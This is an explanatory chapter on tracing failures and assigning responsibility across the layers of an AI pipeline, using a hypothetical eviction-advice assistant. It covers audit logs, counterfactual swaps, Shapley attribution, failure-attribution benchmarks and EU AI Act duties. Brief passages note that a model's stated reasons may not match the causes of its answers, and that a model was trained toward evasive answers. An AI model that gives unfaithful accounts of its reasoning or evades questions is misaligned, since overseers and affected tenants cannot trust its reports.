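Saved outputs make it easier to isolate the effect of each swap. To test the ranker, the integrator can start from the forty passages that the retriever returned in May instead of searching an index that has since changed.

Anthropic used the third step within a single layer, the system prompt. It removed lines to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than it had run before launch. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the length limit.

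### What to save beforehand

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed recording how data flows into a decision and what the decision leads to, across every component and organisation involved. They observed that people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one piece of software or company to another. A faulty sensor can then cause problems far away that nobody traces back to it. Good records can also clear a party. If the search company can show that it delivered the passage on court orders, the council can look instead at whoever dropped it afterwards.

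*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds the human decisions, such as who approved a release and on what conditions. The records for the housing assistant might look like this.

| Layer | Save with each request | Save with each version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Category, score and action | Model, labelling policy and threshold |
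| Retriever | All forty passages and their scores | Embedder and a copy of the index |
| Ranker | The order of the passages, including those below the cut-off | Weights and cut-off |
| System prompt | The full text sent to the model | Reason for the change and who approved it |
| Model | The answer, the model name returned and the settings that control randomness | The provider's published rules and notices of changes |

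Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, borrow from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. They want records from a system's commissioning through to its investigation, but not records of everything. Each record should be relevant to the people who will ask for an account, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They also warn that incomplete records can lead investigators to the wrong cause. An integrator that logs only its prompts will tend to blame them for failures, even when another layer caused them.

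Protecting the tenant's privacy makes replay harder. Her message may mention her debts and her children, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the main log could hold a redacted summary and a hash, a short code computed from the full text. Investigators can later use the hash to prove that nobody altered the message, but they need the full text to rerun the pipeline. The integrator therefore has to keep the full text, under tighter access and with a date for deleting it. That date limits how long a tenant has to complain and still get a proper investigation, so choosing it is a value judgment and belongs in the choice record.

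Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a classifier designed to make its decisions traceable. It decides what kind of data the company is storing. A field called "age", for example, might hold a person's age or the lifetime of a temporary file. With each label, the classifier returns the rule that matched, if any, a trace of the evidence, and the versions of the context, rules and prompt. In one case, reviewers used these records, without rerunning the language model, to reconstruct why a piece of data had received its label. Meta also reclassifies data with one piece of evidence removed at a time, and sends a case to a person if removing a single weak signal changes the result.

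Fixed rules settle about 85% of Meta's cases, and the matched rule fully explains the outcome in each of them. For the rest, the record contains the evidence that a language model received and cited, which is useful but doesn't establish what produced the model's output. The same is true of all the housing assistant's answers.

Dividing a system into layers can make its outcomes traceable. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarized industrial shift logs for the next crew. At first, a single prompt produced the whole summary, so the engineers could not trace a wrong field to a particular decision. They rebuilt the system so that ordinary software copied facts such as times and severity levels, while the model answered only narrow questions, each tied to a numbered log entry. An engineer can now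 trace a wrong answer to its log entry. Microsoft tested this only on invented logs, but the gain comes from the design, so it should carry over to real ones.

### Two changes that do little harm alone

Records can identify what changed, but Ojewale and colleagues concede that they do not explain causes. For that, the integrator has to run the swaps. Suppose it has made two changes to the housing assistant. A new prompt tells the model to use only the retrieved passages, to stop it inventing law. A new ranker prefers short passages in plain language. An answer counts as harmful here if it advises a tenant to leave although no court has ordered it. Lawyers find these shares of harmful answers:

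| | Old ranker | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 2% | 4% |
| New prompt | 3% | 15% |

The new ranker often pushes the long passage on court orders out of the top five. Under the old prompt, the model usually filled the gap from its own knowledge, but the new prompt forbids that, which plausibly explains the outcome.

If the integrator had tested each change separately before launch, it would have found that the prompt adds one point and the ranker two. It would have expected a rate of 5% with both and might have accepted that. The actual rate is 15%. The excess is the interaction between the changes:

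15 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 10 percentage points.

The total rise is 13 points, so separate tests would have missed ten-thirteenths of the added harm, or about 77%.

Testing one layer at a time after the failure errs in the opposite direction, by overstating each layer's effect. Restoring the old prompt lowers the rate from 15% to 4%, a fall of 11 points, and restoring the old ranker instead lowers it to 3%, a fall of 12. These effects add up to 23 points, although the rate rose by only 13, because each includes the whole interaction. An investigator who tried only one of these swaps would conclude that a single layer had caused nearly all of the increase. Measuring how much of the harm came from the combination requires all four cells of the table.

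The table is already enough for planning a repair. Restoring either layer removes most of the harm, so the integrator can choose whichever is cheaper or loses less of what the change was meant to achieve.

### Dividing the interaction

A council or an insurer may still want a figure for each change. Introducing the changes one at a time and recording how much each adds gives figures that depend on the order. The prompt adds 1 point and the ranker 12 if the prompt comes first, but the prompt adds 11 and the ranker 2 if the ranker comes first.

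The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over all the possible orders. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, use it to remove this dependence on order. For two causes, each one's share is the average of its effect with the other in its old state and in its new state:

prompt: ½ × [(3 − 2) + (15 − 4)] = 6 points

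ranker: ½ × [(4 − 2) + (15 − 3)] = 7 points.

Each change's share is its separate effect plus half of the interaction. The prompt gets 1 + 5 = 6 and the ranker gets 2 + 5 = 7, which add up to the full 13.

The equal split comes from the method's assumptions, not from the data. As *Compositional RL* (2026) sets out, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal credit, a part that never changes the result gets nothing, and shares from separate problems can be added together. These conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but the interaction needed both changes, so no experiment could show that half of it belonged to the prompt.

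Other conventions are just as consistent. If the new ranker had been running since March and the prompt arrived in May, one could credit the changes in the order they were made, assigning 2 points to the ranker and 11 to the prompt. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) prefer a fixed order when they explain changes in a shop's revenue in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*. They object that the Shapley method averages over impossible orders when the causes have a known order.

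The shares also depend on what counts as one change. Suppose the new prompt consists of two added lines, and the ten-point interaction appears only when both lines and the new ranker are present. Counting the lines as separate changes splits the interaction three ways. The ranker's share then falls from 7 points to about 5.3 and the prompt's rises to 7.7, even though tenants were told the same things. A search company that wanted a smaller share could ask for a more detailed list of the integrator's changes.

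By design, a layer that did not change gets no share. A different model might still have mentioned court orders under the new prompt and ranker. xAI's account of Grok left this kind of question open. To answer it, the integrator has to swap the model too, even though nobody had changed it. The shares describe what caused a change, not whether anyone deserves blame for their part in it.

### How many runs it takes

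Rare harms need large samples. To compare two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) at the 5% significance level, the number of requests in each condition is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For harmful-answer rates of 2% and 4%, this gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 answers per condition. Lawyers or a well-checked grading model would have to read about 4,560 answers across the four conditions. The integrator's usual 200 questions would yield about four harmful answers at the 2% rate and eight at the 4% rate, a difference that chance could easily produce.

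The interaction is easier to establish because it is so large. With 1,140 requests per condition, the estimate is 10 points and its standard error is about 1.4. The ranking of the two shares is much less certain. The gap between 7 and 6 points equals the gap between the 4% and 3% cells, and confirming it would take about 5,300 requests per condition. With only 1,140, an investigator can say that most of the damage came from the two changes acting together, but not that the ranker accounted for more of it.

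To learn how the assistant treats tenants in general, the integrator should test many different requests. To learn why one tenant got her answer, the integrator should rerun her message many times, because a language model's output varies from run to run and one good result is weak evidence. *llmSHAP* (2025) recommends either sampling each combination repeatedly or storing one result for each and reusing it. Storing results makes the shares add up properly, but a stored result can be unrepresentative.

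Each layer that changed doubles the number of conditions to test. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent, including planning, memory and tool use. On questions that required combining several facts, a small Llama model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. Adding up a separate effect for each component still explained 91.6% of the variation between combinations. However, tools made so much difference in this experiment that a formula with no interactions was bound to fit fairly well, so this result doesn't justify testing components one by one. Such a formula would have fitted the housing example badly. A good change log is an easier way to save effort, since an investigator who knows that only two layers changed needs to test four conditions instead of 32.

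### When replay is impossible

The integrator can rerun its own prompt and, with the search company's help, an old ranker. It usually cannot rerun the original version of the model provider's layer, because the provider may have retired the model or changed how it runs. The integrator can try the four combinations on a replacement model. If the interaction reappears, the prompt and the ranker are probably enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the old model may have contributed, or the new one may be better at detecting what is missing, and nobody outside the provider can tell which.

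Private logs cause a similar problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that during the Claude Code trouble, a user named Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The symptoms she described closely matched Anthropic's later account. But session files record what the agent did, and Anthropic held the history of what it had changed, when and for which users. For companies that will not share their logs, Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers, which let an auditor verify that a record exists and has not been altered. A pointer would stop a supplier from rewriting its history after a complaint. The council still could not see what the record contains, so the city's contract should give an auditor the right to open it.

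Asking the assistant to explain itself is no substitute for tracing the layers, because its most candid explanation would still leave out half of the cause. The model never received the passage that the ranker dropped and has no information about the change of ranker. Even when a model has the relevant information, Nguyen and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that its stated reasons match the causes of its answers.

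### Having a model find the fault

Reading long logs is slow, so researchers have tried automated failure attribution, in which a language model reads the record of a failed task and identifies the component and step at fault. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures from three agent systems and had experts mark the component and step responsible for each. With complete records, an investigating agent identified the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. When it had only the components' outputs, without their inputs or the system's configuration, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. This is good evidence for saving the full text that reaches each layer. Letting the agent rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3%. In all these tests the agent had the correct answer to the original task,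 and without it the agent found the right step 26.1% of the time.

Newer models do better on short records. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested five recent commercial models on an older benchmark called Who&When. The models found the right step 43% to 52% of the time on records averaging nine steps, and 25% to 39% of the time on records averaging 29 steps. Claude Opus 5 named the right component in 82% of the long records but the right step in only 36%. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long records, so Opus 5 trailed the top scorer, Opus 4.8, by a single record.

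There may be room for quick improvement. When Zheng and colleagues prompted a small open model, Qwen 7B, to identify the faulty step in the short records, it was right at most 14% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found the step in 48% of them. That activity apparently contained far more information about the failure than the model's answers did.

More accurate systems would still need a rule for deciding which error counts as the cause. Who&When marks the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Chen and colleagues mark the point at which failure became inevitable, so if a later component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, that component is at fault. Suppose the ranker drops the passage on court orders and a final check fails to notice. The ranker is at fault under the first rule and the check under the second, and in the housing assistant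 those could belong to different companies. Chen and colleagues' experts did not always agree even when applying the same rule. Before they discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Both benchmarks also require a single cause as the answer. In the housing example, ten of the 13 points came from two changes acting together, so naming any one layer would be an incomplete answer. A model's answer can still save time by suggesting which layer to swap first.

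## Assigning responsibility between the people and organisations involved

Suppose the council has learned from the swaps that a new prompt and a new ranker together caused most of the bad eviction advice. It still has to decide who should be held responsible. The integrator wrote the prompt and the search company supplied the ranker, and each can truthfully say that its own change did little harm alone.

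### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, examines the problem of many hands in government. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson argues that both distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains why these criteria rule out several common excuses. An act normally counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the housing case, ten of the 13 extra percentage points of harmful answers occurred only with both changes, so the prompt and the ranker each count as a cause of those ten. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because everyone who might have done it could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible.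 Ignorance is an excuse only if it was not negligent. The integrator's managers could not have predicted that this ranker would drop this passage, but they should have known that two changes can interact, and they launched without testing them together.

Thompson concedes that the blame individuals deserve can still add up to much less than the harm. In the housing assistant case, a tenant lost her home even though everyone involved may have made only a small mistake.

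In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. Besides the problem of many hands, people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for what the products do. All four could arise here. The integrator might call the missing court order a glitch, a city official might say that the system got it wrong, and the model company's terms might protect its model but disclaim responsibility for the answers.

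### What each company can see

Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem of many hands is worse when suppliers keep control of their parts after the sale, as they do with online services. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. In the case of the housing assistant, the model company and the city both know the integrator, but the model company may never have heard of the city, and the city does not know who labelled the safety company's messages.

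Risk assessments require knowledge of both how a system was made and how people will use it. Often no single company has both, which undermines the assessments. Suppliers also tend to have more power than their customers. A large model provider depends very little on any one integrator, but the integrator may depend on the provider for its whole product and have to accept terms that let the provider change or withdraw the service. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want accountability to follow what each company does in the chain, without assuming that all are equally responsible or that any one is responsible for everything.

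Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map these chains in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched for news about 36 model providers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The map covers about 9,700 organisations. According to one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, so an IBM client could depend on OpenAI without having a contract with it. US federal agencies and the military are among the buyers furthest from the original suppliers.

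The best-connected tenth of companies have 80% of the recorded relationships between companies. A fault at one of them could therefore reach many customers, few of whom could bargain over its terms. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but one of their three measures suggests it is falling, because the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration score has risen. They also count relationships rather than sales.

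The extracted facts seem fairly reliable. In a check of 50 relationships, 45 were right in every detail, one was wrong in one detail, and the researchers could not check the sources for the other four. But the map leaves out private deals and is least complete far from the big model providers, so it probably omits a local integrator's contract with a safety company. The city would have to ask the integrator for a list of its suppliers, then ask each supplier for its own list.

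### What engineers regard as their job

Knowing more about the chain would not help if the people in it thought harm was someone else's concern. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They readily acknowledged that AI can do harm, but usually thought others in the chain should prevent it.

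Some thought this work was outside their power. One compared his job to making a machine that makes pipe, which a customer then uses for gun barrels. Open-source developers said they could not control what people did with their code, and others expected to lose track of their customers as they gained more. Others thought the work was outside their duties. An engineer who had assembled a translation system from existing parts left any bias for the client who would deploy it to deal with. Another had no time for such questions because nobody above him had asked him to consider them. When the work was done, it often went to contractors, who filled in documents about a model's uses and limits.

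Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity lets teams work separately, but it also makes not asking what happens outside one's own part seem like good engineering. A researcher on military AI worried more about measurable bias in a weapon than about whom his customers would aim it at.

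The interviews show how these engineers reasoned, but do not establish that modular work caused them to reason that way. Widder and Nafus had no comparison group of engineers who build whole systems, and their participants also described pressure to grow and to keep customers. Some participants had more power than they might have claimed. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face-detection software into software for identifying people. Another disliked a request to track garment workers and gave it such low priority that the client left.

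### Does a learning system leave nobody responsible?

Some philosophers think the difficulty is not only organisational. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harms they cause. The housing assistant seems to be an example, since nobody at any of the companies chose the sentences that the tenant read.

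Critics reply that people still choose to build, combine and use these systems. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on the arrangements people make as well as on how complex the technology is. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that our existing ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope.

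Much of this dispute is about how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. If they must foresee the particular answer, Matthias is right about the housing assistant. Thompson's standard requires only that they should have expected mistakes of that kind, and anyone who offers an AI system for eviction questions should expect it to leave out important law sometimes. Thompson's standard seems better, because we already apply it to managers who cannot predict exactly what their staff will do.

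Matthias's argument still applies when everyone has taken reasonable care. Even if the companies test the whole pipeline, monitor it and correct every problem they find, a tenant might still get a harmful answer that nobody deserves blame for. But accountability in Bovens's sense does not require blame, so the city can still owe the tenant an explanation, and the integrator can owe one to the city.

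When no one is obviously at fault, people may blame the wrong party. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) warns that the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with less practice at flying by hand and then abruptly returned control to them.

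Even with good intentions, the city could create a crumple zone. Suppose it has a housing officer approve every answer, one a minute. The officer sees the draft but not the passage that ranked sixth. After the tenant leaves, the record shows that the officer approved the advice. To be fairly held responsible for it, the officer would need access to the passages, enough time to read them, and the authority to hold an answer back.

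### When separate layers help

Layering has advantages for accountability. Each part can have a named owner, a written contract and its own tests. The council can also read a system prompt but not a model's weights, so if one company had trained a single model to do everything, the choices now made in separate layers might be hidden inside it.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the market determines whether having separate suppliers also helps people get a remedy. The paper distinguishes stopping a harm (recourse), restoring the person's earlier position (repair), compensating them (reparation) and keeping the harm from happening again (prevention). In its hypothetical example, an update makes a speech-to-text model worse at transcribing a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter patients'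 records and cause another company's model to misjudge who is at risk of sepsis.

If many independent companies compete, a hospital can easily replace its sepsis model and demand a refund. But the replacement may use the same faulty records, and the companies may not know about one another. If one company supplies everything, it can test and repair the whole system, but it has little reason to admit fault, and the hospital may be unable to drop one part without dropping the rest. Hopkins and colleagues also consider a market in which one company supplies all the models and another runs the records platform. The platform's owner can observe both the model updates and their effects on patients.

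The analysis is conceptual, with no interviews or fieldwork. Part of it still fits the Claude Code case, in which Anthropic could fix the faults itself while outsiders depended on its account of them.

Layering therefore helps when the customer can inspect or test a part, knows who supplies it, and can replace it or insist on a change. A prompt that the integrator keeps secret is no easier for the council to examine than a model's weights. Layering helps least when the harm comes from a combination of parts. Naming an owner for each part could even make this problem worse, by encouraging each owner to consider only its own part. Widder and Nafus suggest also strengthening the connections between suppliers and customers, for example with contracts that oblige suppliers to answer customers' questions about how they made a product.

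### Four ways to assign duties

In the earlier example of the answer that failed to mention court orders, one rule would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The integrator would be responsible for the prompt and the cut-off, the search company for its embedder and ranker, and the model company for its training. This rule works well for individual choices but offers little help when choices combine to cause harm, because several parties could each have prevented the harm by changing their own part.

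A rule based on knowledge would cover some of the cases that a rule based on control misses. If the search company knows that its embedder works badly for people who don't use legal terms, it should warn the integrator, even though the integrator chose the product. The duty should also cover what a competent supplier would have found out, because companies that had to answer only for what they knew would have a reason not to run tests.

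Who benefits from a system is also relevant, though it is a better guide to who should help pay for a remedy than to who can explain what happened. It seems fair that those who gain from a system should bear its costs, and here the suppliers earn fees and the city saves staff time. However, the landlord probably gained most from this answer and had nothing to do with the assistant.

The last rule gives the duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose that each year 300 of every 1,000 tenants who ask about eviction don't learn about court orders, and that each party has one possible way to fix this.

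| Remedy | Yearly cost | Extra tenants informed | Cost per tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| City puts a notice about court orders above every answer | $1,000 | 100 | $10 |
| Integrator rewrites the prompt and reserves a place for the housing code | $5,000 | 240 | $21 |
| Search company trains its embedder on ordinary people's questions | $40,000 | 180 | $222 |
| Model company trains its model to state the law plainly | $400,000 | 150 | $2,667 |

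The notice costs the least per tenant, but on its own it leaves 200 tenants uninformed. If the notice and the integrator's changes work independently, using both leaves 40 uninformed, and the integrator's changes cost only $31 for each additional tenant informed. The rule should therefore be based on the best set of precautions, because giving the whole duty to the party that can act most cheaply could let everyone else do nothing.

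The answer also depends on how many customers one counts. If 500 cities use the same model and have the same problem, the model company would spend $400,000 to inform 75,000 tenants, or about $5 each, making it the cheapest of the four. No single city would discover this from its own figures. The model company might, but it would have a reason to overstate the cost.

A review in the online law journal Jotwell of the work by Cobbe and colleagues cautions that it may be impossible to identify which company, or even which combination of companies, caused a given output. The review also cautions that rules aimed at the biggest suppliers may protect them by creating barriers for new competitors.

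None of the four rules is enough alone, but each can assign a different duty. Control can determine who explains a choice, knowledge who must give a warning, benefit who contributes to compensation, and the cost of prevention who changes what. Parties will also need a way to pass problems back to the supplier best placed to fix them. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) points out that the small companies that serve customers directly may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk.

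### One party to answer for the combination

To address the shortfall in individual blame, Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to oversee how an organisation works and to change it when necessary. If they neglect that duty, others will know whom to hold responsible, even when many people contributed to the failure. Thompson acknowledges the irony that this involves even more people, though with more precisely defined duties.

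For the housing assistant, the integrator should have this duty because it chose the layers, can run them together, and is the only company with a contract with every other party. It should test the combination before launch and after each change, keep the records needed for replay, and explain any harmful answer to the city, whichever layer contributed to it. It need not accept all the blame. If the model company changed its model without notice, the integrator can show what it had tested and when it noticed the change, and the city can direct its questions to the model company.

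The duty is fair only if the integrator has the means to carry it out. Its contracts must let it test suppliers' parts, receive notice of changes and get answers to questions. If a large model provider refuses these terms, the integrator can choose another model or add its own checks. If neither is good enough, it should tell the city that it cannot take responsibility for the assistant's advice on evictions, and the city must decide whether to offer that advice.

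Thompson wants overseers to be knowledgeable and independent, but recognises that these aims can conflict. The integrator knows most about the pipeline but also makes money from it. The city should therefore name an official who can read the logs, commission tests and switch the assistant off without the integrator's consent.

The completed choice record adds columns showing who must answer for each choice, whom they answer to, and what the other parties owe them. The new columns follow, with related rows combined.

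| Choice | Who answers | To whom | What others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer AI advice on evictions | City | Council and tenants | Integrator reports the known rate of omissions |
| Build on this model | Integrator | City | Model company gives notice of changes and retirements |
| Train the model towards conciliatory, evasive answers | Model company | Integrator | Integrator sends it examples of evasive answers |
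| Rank the integrator's instructions above the user's | Model company | Integrator | Integrator tests direct questions about legal rights |
| Rank passages by predicted clicks | Search company | Integrator | Integrator reports useful passages that rank too low |
| Keep the top five passages | Integrator | City | Search company supplies all forty, with scores |
| Use one category for unlawful acts; count split votes as "unlawful" | Safety company | Integrator | Integrator reports tenants' questions that the classifier misjudged |
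| Block messages that score above 0.5 | Integrator | City | Safety company explains how it produced the scores |
| Suggest mediation first; avoid legal advice | Integrator for the wording, city for approving it | City; council | Tenants' lawyers review the wording |
| Start a review when omissions reach 16% | Integrator | City | City agrees the limit before launch |
| Set a date for deleting conversations | City | Council and tenants | Integrator preserves any conversation under dispute |
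| Combine these layers | Integrator | City | All suppliers allow joint tests and answer questions |

Only the city answers directly to the council. The model, search and safety companies answer to the integrator, so the integrator's contracts should oblige them to respond to questions the council sends through it. Without such a term, the council would know which company was responsible but could not make it explain itself.

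The tenant should be able to complain to the city and get a reply from it, whichever company supplied the faulty part, without having to work through this table. The city can stop the bad advice the same day by switching the assistant off, and the integrator can change the prompt and the cut-off to protect the next tenant. The city and the companies can share the cost of compensating her. But only the landlord or a court can give her back her home, so the city's most urgent duty is to get her a lawyer before the landlord lets it to someone else.

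## What the law requires of each party

Most of the duties in the completed choice record would bind the companies only if the city wrote them into its contracts. The European Union bases a company's legal duties on its role in the supply chain. US courts mostly apply older rules on employment, defective products and negligence to each new kind of supplier. The tenant's case can test both approaches.

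### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU's 2024 AI Act uses "provider" more broadly than engineers do. The definition reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* covers anyone who develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. The housing assistant therefore has at least two providers, because the model company provides a general-purpose model and the integrator a system. The city would usually be a deployer, but it may count as the system's provider if it commissioned the assistant and runs it under its own name.

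Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, according to a timeline from the European Commission (2025). They must document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

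The heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, a category defined mostly by a system's purpose. These providers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Deployers of high-risk systems have fewer duties. The law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists them, including following the provider's instructions, appointing competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it and suspending its use if a risk appears.

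The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
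| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

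Other high-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A company can therefore avoid the Act's requirements by leaving a flawed system as it is.

The housing assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act. The relevant entry on the high-risk list, reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant and withdraw them. The Act's introduction mentions housing assistance as one of these services (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 58*), and the European Commission gives the example of a system that directly affects access to housing benefits. The assistant gives advice about a private landlord and makes no such decisions. The Act would therefore have given the tenant more protection against a system that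 wrongly refused her a rent subsidy than against this assistant, which contributed to the loss of her home.

### When a change makes a company the provider

A company can take on a provider's duties by changing someone else's system. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
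- makes a substantial modification to one;
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

If city staff start using the housing assistant to decide which tenants qualify for emergency rent aid, the city replaces the integrator as the provider of that high-risk system. The integrator must still cooperate, which since the 2026 amendments expressly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The amendments also added fines for refusing, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

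However, the integrator owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in its terms might be enough, and the city would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access the suppliers will give. It exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, but not suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds it unclear whether such a supplier still owes help under that paragraph. The paper appeared in a series that Apple and Microsoft, among others, supported or contributed to.

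It is also hard to tell which modifications are "substantial". The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider that describes many future changes in that assessment can therefore make more of them without a new assessment. In one of Schnurr's examples, an employer uses the vendor's settings menu to lower the shortlist cut-off in its recruitment software. No code or training data changes, but different people get interviews, and the law does not clearly settle whether the modification is substantial. The same doubt applies to changes to system prompts, filters and safety thresholds.

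Combinations of AI systems are harder still. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it had declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. No single system has had a substantial modification, but the risk to patients has changed.

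Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial one. This would catch gradual change in a single system, but someone would still have to be responsible for checking the chain. The Act doesn't even appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines from the Commission treat interconnected systems as high-risk when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps establish which combinations the Act covers, but not who is accountable for them.

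A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold has little to do with values. Fine-tuning like that in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments could change the reasons a model gives with far less computing power, and the original company would still legally be the model's provider.

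Layering also affects who enforces the Act. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system if one company or corporate group made both the system and its general-purpose model. Otherwise, the Commission supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the system. The housing assistant would have two supervisors, and its most serious failures arise at the boundary between their responsibilities.

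### Liability for defective software

The AI Act sets duties for companies, but someone who is harmed usually has to seek compensation under a different law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy. It applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, and five had made no progress that the firm could find. A claimant normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is in national law, so the new rules may start late in some countries.

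The directive suits layered products. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from any one of them, so the tenant would not have to work out each company's share. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others.

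The rule on components still fits some failures poorly. The new ranker did most of its harm in combination with the new prompt, so the search company could argue that the ranker is not defective and that the integrator combined the parts badly. If a court agreed, the integrator alone would be liable. That result is defensible because the integrator was best able to test the combination, but it gives the search company little reason to help with those tests.

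The directive also helps claimants prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant has shown that this is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessively difficult", which may conflict with the directive. An integrator therefore has good reason to save the output of every layer, because those records may be its best defence.

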